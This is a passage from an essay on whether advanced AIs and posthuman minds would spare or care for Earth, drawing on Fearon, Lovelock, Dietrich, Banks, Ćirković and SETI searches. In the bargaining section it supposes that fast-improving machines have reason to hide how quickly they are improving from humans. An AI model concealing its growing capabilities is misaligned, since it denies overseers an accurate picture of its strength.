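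Fearon argued that fully rational sides with the same information would agree about the odds of winning a war. They disagree when one side knows something the other doesn't, and often that side can't just share what it knows. Each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so the other has no reason to believe its claims, and revealing its plans to prove them may spoil the plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good offensive plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have made it less likely to work.

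A side may also not know how much the other would suffer in a war. Suppose A can make one final offer and knows only that B would lose between 0 and 0.4 in a war, with all values equally likely. B will always accept a demand of 0.6. If A demands 0.75, B accepts with probability 0.625 and otherwise fights, which leaves A with 0.5. A can then expect 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.66. This is the best A can do, and it carries a 37.5 percent risk of war. If the prize is ten times as valuable and the damage is the same, A's best demand is 0.615 of the prize, and the risk is still 37.5 percent.

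Some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon mentioned the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He thought such cases were rare because the sides can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Enormous wealth makes compensation easier, but it can't create a second Earth for a mind that wants this one, or a second place at the top of a singleton. Robert Powell (2006) argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for bargains that both sides prefer to war. For example, a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, more than either can expect from fighting. But the loser may reject the result and fight after all.

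### Promises that nobody can enforce

Promises can fail even if both sides know everything and have peaceful intentions. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.95. After that, B would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win, so it would have to accept whatever A left it, possibly almost nothing. If B fights now, it can expect 0.3. Both would be better off if A promised B a permanent share of 0.35 and kept the promise, but A will later gain by breaking it, and B will be too weak to resist.

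A could try to compensate B in advance by letting it have the whole prize until the balance of power changes. This works only if the period before the change is valuable enough. If that period contains a tenth of the total value, B gets at most 0.1 by waiting but expects 0.3 by fighting. Patience makes the problem worse, because minds that plan for billions of years would put nearly all the value in the later period.

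Fearon pointed out that a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so B could have a reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger and would be able to push harder in the Balkans, even if it never attacked anyone.

Humans facing fast-improving machines are in B's position. Tipler sees no reason for violence between them because the machines will want to leave. But a machine that sincerely plans to leave cannot easily guarantee what it will want after redesigning itself, or what its successors will want. People who expect to lose all their bargaining power might attack while they still can, and the machines have a reason to hide how quickly they are improving.

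The same difficulty arises when the prize is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Asteroids and stars would raise the same worry on a larger scale, since whoever gets them can use them to build more machines. Fearon found that such a dispute leads to war only under restrictive conditions. Even the smallest possible transfer has to sharply change each side's odds of winning, so two sides that can trade territory in small pieces may avoid the problem.

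An authority above both sides, such as a singleton, could also help by enforcing A's promise, or A could give up some of its new strength. European states sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this purpose. An AI might share its latest designs, if the others could check that it had not kept back the best ones.

Fearon's model does not predict that advanced minds will fight. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

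### When plenty does help

Abundance removes the motive for war when wants saturate, meaning that beyond some point more of the prize is worth nothing. Suppose A has no use for more than 0.4 of the prize and B has no use for more than 0.3. Any division that gives each at least that much satisfies both. If A's chance of winning a war later rises to 0.95, A still has no reason to break the agreement, because it has no use for the rest. If wants stay fixed while the prize keeps growing, everyone eventually has all they can use.

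Wants that weaken as they are met, but never disappear, help less. If satisfaction follows the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the prize gives half the satisfaction of the whole, the bargaining range in the original example widens from 0.5–0.7 to 0.25–0.91. The wider range makes mistakes about strength less dangerous, but it does not solve the problem of A's future strength, because A still wants more and will still be able to take it.

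Tipler's picture therefore works for minds that want a fixed amount and trust that their neighbours do too. A mind that has all it wants may still seize territory for protection if it doubts its neighbours, and two minds that each want to be the most powerful can't both be satisfied, however many resources there are. Tipler also describes his AIs as expanding, which suggests that no fixed amount would satisfy them.

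### How long "unlimited" lasts

Tipler and Schmidhuber both assume that space has so many resources that nobody would need to fight over them. Whether this is true depends on how fast demand grows.

The huge surplus of sunlight that Schmidhuber cites could disappear quickly. If a civilization already used all the light that reaches the Earth, and its energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would need the Sun's whole output within about 1,100 years.

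The galaxy's resources would not last much longer. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years becomes 1.02⁸²⁰⁰ times as large, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than three economies the size of the present one. Economic value can grow without using more matter, through better designs or music, but making every atom ten million times as productive would postpone the limit by only about 800 years.

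It could not reach the galaxy's resources that quickly anyway. Suppose it spreads in every direction at the speed of light and immediately uses everything it reaches. After 1,000 years it occupies a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years. At 2 percent annual growth, its demand doubles over the next 35 years, while the volume of the sphere increases by only about 11 percent.

The abundance could last if growth stopped early enough or slowed to the pace at which the frontier moves. Otherwise, shortages would begin near the centre of the settled sphere, where the Earth is, because every nearby star would already have an owner and the frontier would be too far away to supply anything in time. Machines living around the Sun would then have a reason to use the Earth's resources.

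## Lovelock, Dietrich and Banks: reasons advanced minds might have to care for a planet

Advanced minds that aren't hostile to anyone could still leave the Earth with a warming climate and a shrinking number of species unless they had a reason to repair it. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, expected intelligent machines to want to repair it for their own safety. The philosopher Eric Dietrich proposed building machines that would want to do so on moral grounds. The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a civilization rich enough to keep planets wild because it likes them that way.

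### Lovelock's overheating planet

Lovelock wrote *Novacene* (2019) when he was 99. The title is his name for a coming age in which electronic beings replace humans as the cleverest inhabitants of the Earth. He called these beings cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. He expected them to live peacefully with people because both would need a cool planet.

The argument builds on the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. It holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Our Cyborg Progeny*, published in the London Review of Books, the critic Meehan Crist explains that Lovelock calculated the Sun's output had risen by 20 percent over 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the surface to 50°C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Lovelock thought life had prevented this,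 because plants and plankton take carbon dioxide out of the air, and the shells of dead plankton pile up as chalk and limestone.

In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet that has only black and white daisies and orbits a slowly brightening star. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm themselves, so they do best while the planet is cold, and their spread warms it. White daisies reflect sunlight and stay cool, so they take over as the star brightens, and their spread cools the planet. Together these effects keep the temperature within a comfortable range without any intention on the daisies' part.

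Many biologists were unconvinced by the Gaia hypothesis. Richard Dawkins thought it conflicted with Darwinian evolution, and Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism". Watson himself later suggested that complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate stayed stable, so observers should not be surprised to find themselves on one. These objections do not refute Lovelock's argument about cyborgs, which depends only on the weaker claim that living things strongly affect the climate. Earth scientists now widely accept that claim.

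The Earth's surface averages about 15°C. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, Lovelock suggested that 30°C might be a tipping point. If the sea surface warmed to around 40°C, evaporation would fill the air with water vapour, which traps heat and so causes more evaporation. He put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average of 47°C. Beyond that, the warming would be irreversible, and the sea could eventually become supercritical steam, a state between gas and liquid that dissolves rock and in which machines could not survive either.

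The case for Lovelock's figure of 47°C is weaker than it looks. He also gave it as roughly the hottest weather people can live in, and he described a wartime experiment in which he and a colleague burned their own skin and found that a copper rod at 50°C did damage within a minute. But the temperature that harms skin is a poor guide to the average temperature at which a planet's climate runs away, and computer chips routinely work above 50°C. Some plants also tolerate more heat than Lovelock allowed. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes research that puts the upper limit for land plants at 338 K, about 65°C, because one grass survives that temperature on geothermal ground with the help of a fungus. On this estimate, complex life on land might last until the greenhouse effect runs away. Lovelock's main point still holds, since that event would threaten both plants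 and machines.

Lovelock thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would get near 47°C in the imaginable future. He worried more that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could kill so much life that carbon dioxide built up unchecked, and a planet that was already warm would have less margin. He compared the Earth to a very old person, who may not survive an illness that a young one would recover from.

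### What the machines would need to keep

In another extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) concluded that humans and machines will not go to war "because we need each other". He argued that the cyborgs will look after the organic world because they will need it to regulate the climate.

This argument supports keeping plankton better than it supports keeping people, because plankton remove carbon dioxide and people currently add it. Crist found it "not at all clear" that controlling the climate requires humans, and wondered whether the cyborgs would keep them out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Some species with no obvious use might be safer than people, because it is hard to remove one species from an ecosystem without affecting others. For example, great whales feed at depth and defecate near the surface, which fertilizes the plankton that take up carbon. A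 cautious machine might preserve everything because it did not know which parts mattered, but machines millions of times cleverer than people could probably find out.

Cyborgs could also cool the planet without using living things. Lovelock expected them to be good at geoengineering, and the journalist Corey Powell (2019) mentions in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that they might cover large areas of the surface with mirrors. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* presents such projects as an addition to preserving organic life, but cyborgs that could cool the planet with mirrors would have less need of forests.

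Astronomers expect the Sun to brighten by about 10 percent over the next billion years. To cancel that, machines would have to block about 9 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would take nearly 12 million square kilometres of shade, an area somewhat larger than Europe. Minds that could build a Dyson swarm could do this easily. Living things, however, are already in place and replace themselves without any work from the machines. That is a good reason to keep them until something better is available, and Lovelock may not have been claiming much more, since he wrote that the cyborgs would need organic life "initially at least".

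Lovelock did not expect the arrangement to last. Cyborgs need neither oxygen nor water, and he imagined them replacing green plants with electronic ones, including trees that grow batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would plummet and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote. He supposed that the cyborgs would grieve for humans about as much as humans grieve for their ancestral species.

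Estimates of how long the Novacene would last differ enormously. Powell's report gives about a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth unbearable even for machines. Bryan Appleyard, who edited Lovelock's book, gives about a century in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*. If Appleyard is right, the Sun's brightening hardly matters during the Novacene, and the cyborgs need the planet only as protection against accidents.

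They might not worry about the Sun in any case. In Powell's (2019) interview, *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock said that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so the danger might seem too distant to matter. At that speed, a billion years would feel like ten trillion. Gardening would also feel slow, since a tree that matures in 50 years would seem to take half a million.

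Even a real common danger does not give each machine a reason to contribute to protection against it. In Daisyworld, a white daisy cools itself as well as the planet, so the daisies that regulate the climate are also the ones that spread. A machine that puts up mirrors cools everybody equally but supplies all the resources itself. Lovelock told Appleyard that natural selection would still govern the Novacene. If looking after the climate lowers one group's growth by one percentage point a year, another group that starts at the same size and contributes nothing will be twice as large as the first after about 70 years. So self-interest might save the planet only if the machines could make each other contribute.

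The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who thinks well of the Gaia concept, told Powell that predictions like Lovelock's depend on untested ideas about how brains work and what consciousness is. Crist pointed out that the book has no citations and Lovelock never considers whether people might cut their emissions in time to save themselves.

### Dietrich's better machines

Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that people should build morally better machines and then go extinct. The argument does not require the planet to be useful to anyone.

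He starts with the damage people do to other species. He cites biologists who thought that up to 20 percent of species could disappear within 30 years. That period ends in 2037, and recorded extinctions are far below 20 percent of known species. But his argument depends only on the weaker premise that people are wiping out other species much faster than they would otherwise disappear.

People also treat each other badly, and Dietrich doubts that education can fix this, because he thinks evolution causes much of the worst behaviour. His examples are rape and the abuse of children by stepfathers, which he compares with how male langur monkeys kill infants when they take over a troop. Researchers have strongly disputed the evolutionary explanation of rape. Even if it is correct, an evolved tendency need not produce the same amount of violence in every society. The declines in raiding, crime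 and cruelty that Pinker described happened without anyone redesigning human nature.

Dietrich thinks humanity used to have a good enough reason to continue, because art, science and human kindness would have disappeared if people went extinct. But he thinks that if people can build machines that have "the better angels of our nature" and no urge to harm others, people should then "exit, stage left", because those machines can carry on what was worth keeping and let the rest of the world live in peace.

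That last step doesn't follow. If machines can preserve what is good about humanity, people lose one reason to continue, but they have others, such as wanting to live. The machines could protect other species from people without humans going extinct. People could also try to remove the same harmful tendencies from themselves, which many transhumanists would prefer. Dietrich's machines are supposed to regard all life on Earth, including human life, with equal favour, so they might well try to talk humanity out of going extinct.

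Dietrich called the prospects for building such machines "moderately good". He admitted the technology was still a long way off, but thought researchers already had the right foundation in computationalism, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation. If the theory is true, researchers will eventually find the algorithms that govern the human mind, and could then leave out at least some of the ones that make people behave abominably.

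Computationalism supports the idea that a machine could have a mind, but it doesn't show that the good parts of a human mind can be separated from the bad. According to Dietrich, some stepfathers are dangerous because males evolved to favour their own offspring. The same preference helps to make parents devoted, and a designer who removed it might remove the devotion too. Engineers have also built capable AI systems by training them on huge amounts of human writing, rather than by first working out the algorithms of the mind as Dietrich expected, so they never identified the bad parts they would need to leave out.

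It is also unclear what moral machines would do about nature. Dietrich would give them the best moral theories, but he says they still won't know whether morality depends on consequences or on the actions themselves. A machine that judges by consequences might decide that wild animals suffer too much from hunger and predators, and redesign their ecosystems. One that follows a rule against harming others might leave the animals alone, but it might also leave a polluted river alone because it didn't cause the pollution. Neither machine would necessarily repair the damage people have done to the Earth.

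Dietrich worries mostly about what would inspire the machines. To keep them from discriminating by religion or ethnicity, their makers would give them a purely scientific view of the world. He connects this with the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. Machines with such a view might feel no awe, and so create no art or profound science. They might keep improving themselves until they had engineered "a race of serene Buddhas", and then stop.

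Dietrich replies that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness is so hard to explain, would fill the machines with wonder. But if this makes them curious again, they could always use more energy and more computers to pursue their questions, so they might be safer for the Earth if they stayed as serene as Buddhas.

Dietrich's explanation of human evil also applies to his machines if they face the kind of selection Moravec expected among his Exes. He accepts that some machines will probably turn out bad and that the others will have to deal with them, but he doesn't discuss what happens if the bad ones multiply faster.

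### Banks's wild planets

Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a society of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, where nobody lacks anything and AIs called Minds run most things. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained how this fictional society works.

Few people in Banks's Culture live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and spin once a day. The spin provides both gravity and the cycle of day and night, though a ring would have to be nearer 3.7 million kilometres across for full Earth gravity. Banks admitted that there might never be a material strong enough to build one. Each Orbital has twenty times the Earth's surface area and room for perhaps 50 billion people, and he calculated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them. Planets are wasteful by comparison, because nearly all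 their matter lies beneath the inhabitants.

The Culture could get an enormous amount of living space by taking planets apart, but Banks called the idea "delinquent". Its builders make their ring habitats from comets and asteroids, which they would have to clear away anyway to prevent collisions. The Culture also disapproves of terraforming, or altering planets to suit settlers, because it is so easy to build a paradise in space and leave the wilderness as it is.

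The solar system has enough debris for a modest version of this. One of Banks's Orbitals would have a mass of about 4 × 10²¹ kilograms. The asteroid belt, at about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, is too small to supply even one, but the icy bodies beyond Neptune amount to perhaps a fiftieth of the Earth's mass, enough for about thirty. These could house 1.5 trillion people, more than 180 times the present population, without the need to dismantle a planet. But a population growing by 2 percent a year would fill them in about 260 years. Dismantling the Earth would then provide enough material to house another 75 trillion.

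A stable population with Orbitals therefore doesn't need planets, but a growing one would find them very tempting. The Culture's population grows slowly. By convention, each person gives birth to one child, which everyone can do because people in the Culture can change sex at will.

Banks also thought that life in space would weaken governments and companies. On a planet, an army can surround a rebel town. Space habitats are harder to besiege because they have to be nearly self-sufficient, and a ruler who destroys a rebellious one loses everything it would have produced. Rulers have to defeat every revolt to keep control, so the habitats eventually go free. Inside each habitat, people depend so heavily on one another that they share what they have. Banks summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without".

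Anarchy between habitats is not obviously good for planets. Those who want to protect a planet have to win every time, because a single loss is enough for others to take its metal. The Culture relies mostly on manners, which people enforce by mocking offenders and not inviting them to parties. If someone wants to be emperor of a less advanced world, Contact, the branch that deals with other civilizations, can follow them anywhere and prevent them from doing harm.

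Contact can keep up with them because its ships travel faster than light, but Banks called the cosmology behind those ships "totally fake". Without faster-than-light travel, a group that leaves at nearly the speed of light, a century before its pursuers, will have about a century at its destination before they arrive to stop it.

The Minds have little wish to expand. Their designers make them want to live, experience and understand, and they find the galaxy endlessly interesting. Banks considered a machine that copies itself until it has turned the whole universe into copies, and asked, "where is the fun in that?" He thought an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. Such machines occasionally appear in the Culture's galaxy, probably by accident, but he expected the Minds to outwit them, adjust their software and befriend them.

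A taste for variety would give the Minds a reason to spare a forest, which is more interesting than another thousand copies of the same machine. But Banks also wrote that interest comes from the unknown, so their interest might fade as they came to understand the forest, much as Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest in life. The forest would be most likely to keep their interest if it kept evolving.

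A story can show that a set of motives and institutions is internally consistent, and it can draw attention to a neglected possibility, such as a rich society in space that has no use for planets. The arithmetic of Orbitals also holds whether or not the Culture exists. But Banks's novels can't show that advanced minds are likely to share the Minds' tastes, because he chose those tastes. Other novelists, including Greg Egan in *Diaspora*, have imagined restrained minds, but their agreement is not evidence about how advanced minds would behave.

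Banks seems to have known how much he was assuming. He noted that his humans show "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry", and thought that real human history was not encouraging. When an interviewer asked whether gods would actually be like the Minds, he answered, "If we're lucky" (quoted in Alan Jacobs's 2009 essay on the Culture for The New Atlantis). Even the Culture fights a major war with the Idirans, and part of its population breaks away rather than join in.

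### Caring for a planet after leaving it

In the hopeful scenario, advanced minds repair the Earth and then leave, but Lovelock's reason for looking after the planet applies only to minds that stay. His cyborgs keep the Earth cool because they would otherwise overheat, like everything else on it. A machine living in an asteroid gains nothing from the Earth's climate, and one that plans to move there needs the planet to last only until it leaves.

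Self-interest also wouldn't lead a machine to repair the Earth, only to keep it cool. Lovelock wanted the Earth to be as cool as possible, and he admired the way living things had brought carbon dioxide down to 180 parts per million 18,000 years ago. But that was during the last ice age, when ice covered most of Canada and much of northern Europe. A machine that followed his advice literally might prefer that climate to the one people are used to, and it would have no reason to bring back extinct birds.

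Minds that repair the Earth and then leave would need a reason to care for a place they don't expect to see again. Hikers who carry their rubbish out of such places do it because they care about the place or about whoever comes next. Moral concern for animals and a liking for wild planets can both survive a move to another star. A mind that thinks its own presence does harm may even leave because it cares about the planet. Banks's Culture can let planets stay wild because its people live somewhere else.

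But repairs take time, so minds that want them done must either stay or leave something behind to do them. At the speed Lovelock imagined, a forest's 200-year regrowth would last two million years in a cyborg's experience, so the cyborg would surely want to delegate. Banks's factories suggest a way to do this without anyone enduring the tedium, because they run on machines too simple to be conscious. Such machines might still need protection and occasional repair from minds that no longer live nearby.

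Those minds would also have to care about the Earth itself, not just the kinds of things that live there. Lovelock compared the cyborgs' interest in humans with people's interest in the plants at Kew Gardens. Many of those plants are far from where their species grows wild, and visitors can enjoy them without asking what has happened to that habitat. Cyborgs with the same kind of interest could take samples of Earth's life and leave. If they wanted the living planet to survive where it is, they would have a reason to keep caring for it, and even a faint preference might be enough if that care took few enough resources.

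## Ćirković's city-state: civilizations that stop expanding

A planet might also survive because nobody thinks it is worth taking. Ćirković (2008) argued in *Against the Empire* that advanced civilizations will usually stop expanding once they have the resources of one planetary system, because they will gain more by using those resources well than by seeking more. He meant this to apply to both humanity's descendants and aliens.

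The paper concerns civilizations that have outlived every danger short of the destruction of the universe and can rearrange matter on a large scale with almost perfect precision. Ćirković described two models of how they might develop. An empire-state spreads among the stars, using the resources of an ever larger volume and adding to the number of minds. A city-state stays in its home system, and perhaps a few nearby ones, and tries to become more efficient, above all at computing. Its limits are partly physical and partly chosen. It can still watch the galaxy with telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad. Ćirković called both models extreme and expected real civilizations to be mixtures.

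### Motives without biology

Ćirković thinks many transhumanists contradict themselves. They explain the human urge to spread by natural selection, which favoured creatures that filled every available niche and left many offspring. They expect posthumans to leave biology behind, yet assume that posthumans will pursue the same aims by better means. He argues that if natural selection produced the urge to expand, the urge should fade once selection no longer shapes minds. Digital minds can copy themselves easily, so they have no genes to hand on and no infants to protect, and words such as "parent" and "kin" will change meaning.

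Ćirković expected other motives to take over. One candidate is the wish to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence, which is the main driver of cultural evolution according to the historian of science Steven Dick's Intelligence Principle. Ćirković also suggested that a civilization succeeds to the extent that it can make its surroundings match its wishes. It can control a virtual world completely but never physical matter, so perfectionists will prefer to build virtual worlds.

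But an urge can outlast its cause. People still crave sugar in countries where it is cheap and plentiful, and an upload would begin with the cravings of the person it was copied from. Selection might also continue. Ćirković suggested that another mechanism could replace it, such as Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. But traits acquired that way can still meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, and Hanson's reply to scenarios like this one is that selection among colonists would favour those who still wanted to spread. The Intelligence Principle also sets no limit on growth.

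### Egan's uploads and the people still on Earth

Ćirković's main example of life without biological motives is Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which uploaded minds and their digital descendants live in virtual cities called polises. They can copy themselves, send the copies on long journeys and merge with them afterwards. Ćirković stressed that no biological drive makes them do any of this. They explore the galaxy in many different ways without building an empire.

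In the novel, biological humans still live on Earth a thousand years from now. The digital citizens mostly leave them alone, and the hardware of the polis where the story begins is small enough to fit under the Siberian tundra. Then astronomers discover that two neutron stars are about to collide, close enough for the radiation to wreck the Earth's atmosphere. Two citizens borrow robot bodies, go to warn the humans and offer to upload anyone who wants to escape. Many humans distrust them and refuse. The burst ruins the biosphere, and the citizens upload the survivors who accept.

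Egan's uploads are restrained and, when it matters, kind, but they save people rather than the planet. Ćirković set the catastrophe aside as a dramatic device that makes no astrophysical sense. He may be right about the physics, but the catastrophe is also the main episode in which the uploads do anything for the people on Earth.

After the disaster, one polis sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars, partly to find out why its physics failed to predict the collision. So the citizens do spread, not for any biological reason but because they want knowledge and security, and travel takes few resources. If any of the copies decided to settle somewhere and multiply, nobody at home could stop it.

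### A computer the size of a planetary system

Ćirković gives delay and bandwidth only one sentence, saying that growth beyond some critical size will undermine efficiency, but the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose a computer fills the space inside Neptune's orbit, which is about 60 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Light travels from the Sun to the Earth in 499 seconds, so a signal needs 8.3 hours to cross the computer, and a question and its answer take 16.6 hours. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would get through 60 trillion steps in that time. A mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, as Lovelock imagined, would experience the wait as 19 years. In a computer the size of the Earth, the wait would feel like about 14 minutes. An exchange with someone at the nearest star would feel like 85,000 years.

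Bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second, also grows more slowly than the number of processors. If a computer doubles in every dimension and its parts stay as densely packed, it has eight times as many processors but only four times as much area through which its two halves can exchange signals, so each processor's share of the bandwidth between the halves falls by half.

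A mind that wants all its parts to work closely together should therefore stay small. But delay doesn't limit how many minds there can be. A city-state could found another around a different star, and the two would hardly need to talk. Delay makes a galactic empire hard to govern, but that doesn't necessarily keep it from growing. It also makes restraint hard to enforce, because a government can't stop its colonies from expanding if its orders arrive too late.

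### Cost, ethics, tyranny and history

Ćirković doubted that interstellar expansion would ever be cheap. He thought that the European colonial empires had probably cost more than they brought in, most clearly for Spain and Portugal, and that costs would rise steeply wherever somebody resisted. Better technology would also let a civilization do more with what it already had.

Launching a colony need not take many resources by the standards of a city-state, though. A one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun gives off in roughly a billionth of a second. Even if launching and braking wasted 99.9 percent of the energy, the trip would use only what the Sun gives off in about a millionth of a second. If the probe carried machines that could copy themselves, as Moravec's seed colonies could, those machines would build the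 rest of the colony from local material.

Expansion may still leave everyone worse off. Hanson described a race in which colonists burn through the resources of space as fast as they can, and Ćirković considered this outcome so undesirable that it almost refutes expansion by itself. He thought civilizations would see the danger early and commit themselves to another path. But seeing the danger helps only if they can enforce limits on one another. Fishing fleets have emptied seas that every captain wanted to keep full. Ćirković mentions one such proposal for enforcement, by B. Parkinson, in which efficient city-states contain any neighbour that tries to build an empire. That could work, but the city-states would have to project force well beyond their borders.

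Ćirković's ethical argument is that colonists would contaminate or replace whatever lives on the worlds they settle. NASA ended its Galileo mission by sending the spacecraft into Jupiter so that it could never carry microbes from Earth to its moon Europa. He asked what right posthumans would have to destroy whole alien biospheres, and thought that only the need to survive could justify it, a need that a city-state does not have. The argument is strong for inhabited worlds, but it gives no reason to spare dead planets or the light of stars with no life nearby.

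Ćirković also associated empire with tyranny, as the ancient Greeks did. He thought that a state with large forces for conquest would be tempted to use them on its own citizens. But he called this difference between the models weak, since a compact civilization can be totalitarian too. His fictional example is John C. Wright's *The Golden Age* trilogy, in which a free and peaceful society fills most of the solar system and has reduced its armed forces to one person. By the end, a conflict with a totalitarian rival has made it militaristic and expansionist. Ćirković doubted that the story had to end that way, but a defender of the competitive picture would expect this outcome for a society that had almost completely disarmed.

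Ćirković considered human history his weakest evidence. By his count, there have been no more than two dozen empires, compared with countless city-states from Greece and Babylonia to the Maya. But the rarity of empires doesn't make city-states safe, because a single empire can conquer many of them, as Macedon and then Rome did in Greece.

Stars eventually run out of fuel, which might force even a contented civilization to move. Ćirković replied that fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into energy, and that the dead star's gravity could supply at least ten times as much. That is true of a neutron star or a black hole, but the Sun will become a white dwarf. Matter falling onto a white dwarf releases only about a hundredth of 1 percent of its mass as energy, far less than fusion. A civilization here would need fuel from elsewhere or a much denser object to drop matter onto.

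### The planet inside the city-state

None of these arguments gives a civilization a reason to spare a planet in its own system. Ćirković defines his advanced civilization as one that uses all the energy resources of that system. Taken literally, this includes the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, and the Earth would freeze without it. The delay argument is a further reason to use nearby planets, because a civilization that wants its parts close together will value nearby matter most. Ćirković even allows a city-state to bring resources home from other systems without settling them, and those resources could include whole planets.

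Ćirković's ethical reasoning could support sparing the Earth. If only survival justifies destroying a biosphere, posthumans who can survive without the Earth's share of sunlight should not take it. But he applies the argument to alien life and doesn't discuss life on Earth.

In an earlier paper with Robert Bradbury, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations migrate towards the edge of the galaxy, where colder surroundings make computing more efficient. A civilization that did this would leave its planets behind. The Earth would benefit only if the migrants left before using the solar system's resources, which would be odd for a civilization so focused on efficiency.

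### Growth that cannot continue

Ćirković's civilizations stop expanding because they prefer to, but civilizations might also stop because they can't sustain growth. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum addressed the puzzle, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has found other civilizations if they are common and tend to spread. They argued that the puzzle assumes rapid growth, such as exponential growth, which no civilization may be able to sustain. Civilizations that try run out of resources and collapse, so the ones that last are those that grow slowly or not at all, and these may exist without having filled the galaxy.

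At 2 percent growth, demand for resources soon exceeds what even a frontier moving at the speed of light could supply, which supports their premise. But a civilization could spread across the galaxy without exponential growth if it kept moving outwards. At a thousandth of the speed of light, it would cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, roughly 1 percent of the galaxy's age. The sustainability solution therefore requires civilizations to grow very slowly, stop altogether or collapse before they get far.

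In *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening* (2022), Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a reason civilizations might stop expanding. They started from research on cities, which found that output and energy use rise faster than population, so growth speeds up as a city gets larger. In the equations, the population would become infinite at a definite date. Since that is impossible, the city must reach a crisis first, unless an innovation restarts the process. After each restart, the city has less time before the next crisis.

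For example, suppose that output rises as population to the power of 1.15, a typical figure for cities, and that the population initially grows at 2 percent a year. The population would become infinite after about 330 years. If an innovation resets the process once the population has grown tenfold, the next innovation is needed within about 240 years, and after another tenfold rise, within about 170. Wong and Bartlett suggested that a civilization that has become one connected global city will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them, and will then burn out unless it has foreseen this and chosen stability and well-being over growth. They call that choice a homeostatic awakening, and expect civilizations that make it to lose interest in cosmic expansion and be hard to detect.

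This would be much better for the Earth than Ćirković's city-state, because a civilization that awakens in time may still live on one planet and use very little of its star's light. It's doubtful, though, that the mathematics of cities applies to whole civilizations. Humanity has become far more urban and connected since the 1960s, but its population growth has slowed from about 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent.

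### Searches for galaxies full of machines

Astronomers can test part of Ćirković's claim. They use Nikolai Kardashev's scale, on which a Type II civilization uses the energy of a whole star and a Type III civilization uses the energy of a whole galaxy. Ćirković's city-state is Type II, and his empire-state is Type III or approaching it.

Neither can easily hide the heat it gives off. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper from the G-HAT survey, explains that a civilization in a steady state must get rid of as much energy as it collects. Even starlight used for computing eventually leaves as heat, most naturally in the mid-infrared. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would therefore look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

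In a later paper in the series, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) looked for this in about 100,000 galaxies mapped by NASA's WISE space telescope. They found no galaxy in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared was bright enough that the share could exceed 50 percent, but warm dust can produce the same glow, and one of them is Arp 220, a well-known dusty galaxy.

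These thresholds are high. The search would have missed most civilizations that took a third of their galaxy's light, because it relied on infrared colours and ordinary dust has similar ones. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in the fifth paper of the series, studied only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one, using measurements at 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They tested their method by adding artificial swarms to the data in 1,419 test cases. They could detect a swarm that blocked 4 or 5 percent of the starlight in old, quiet galaxies and about 20 percent in dusty ones that were still forming stars.

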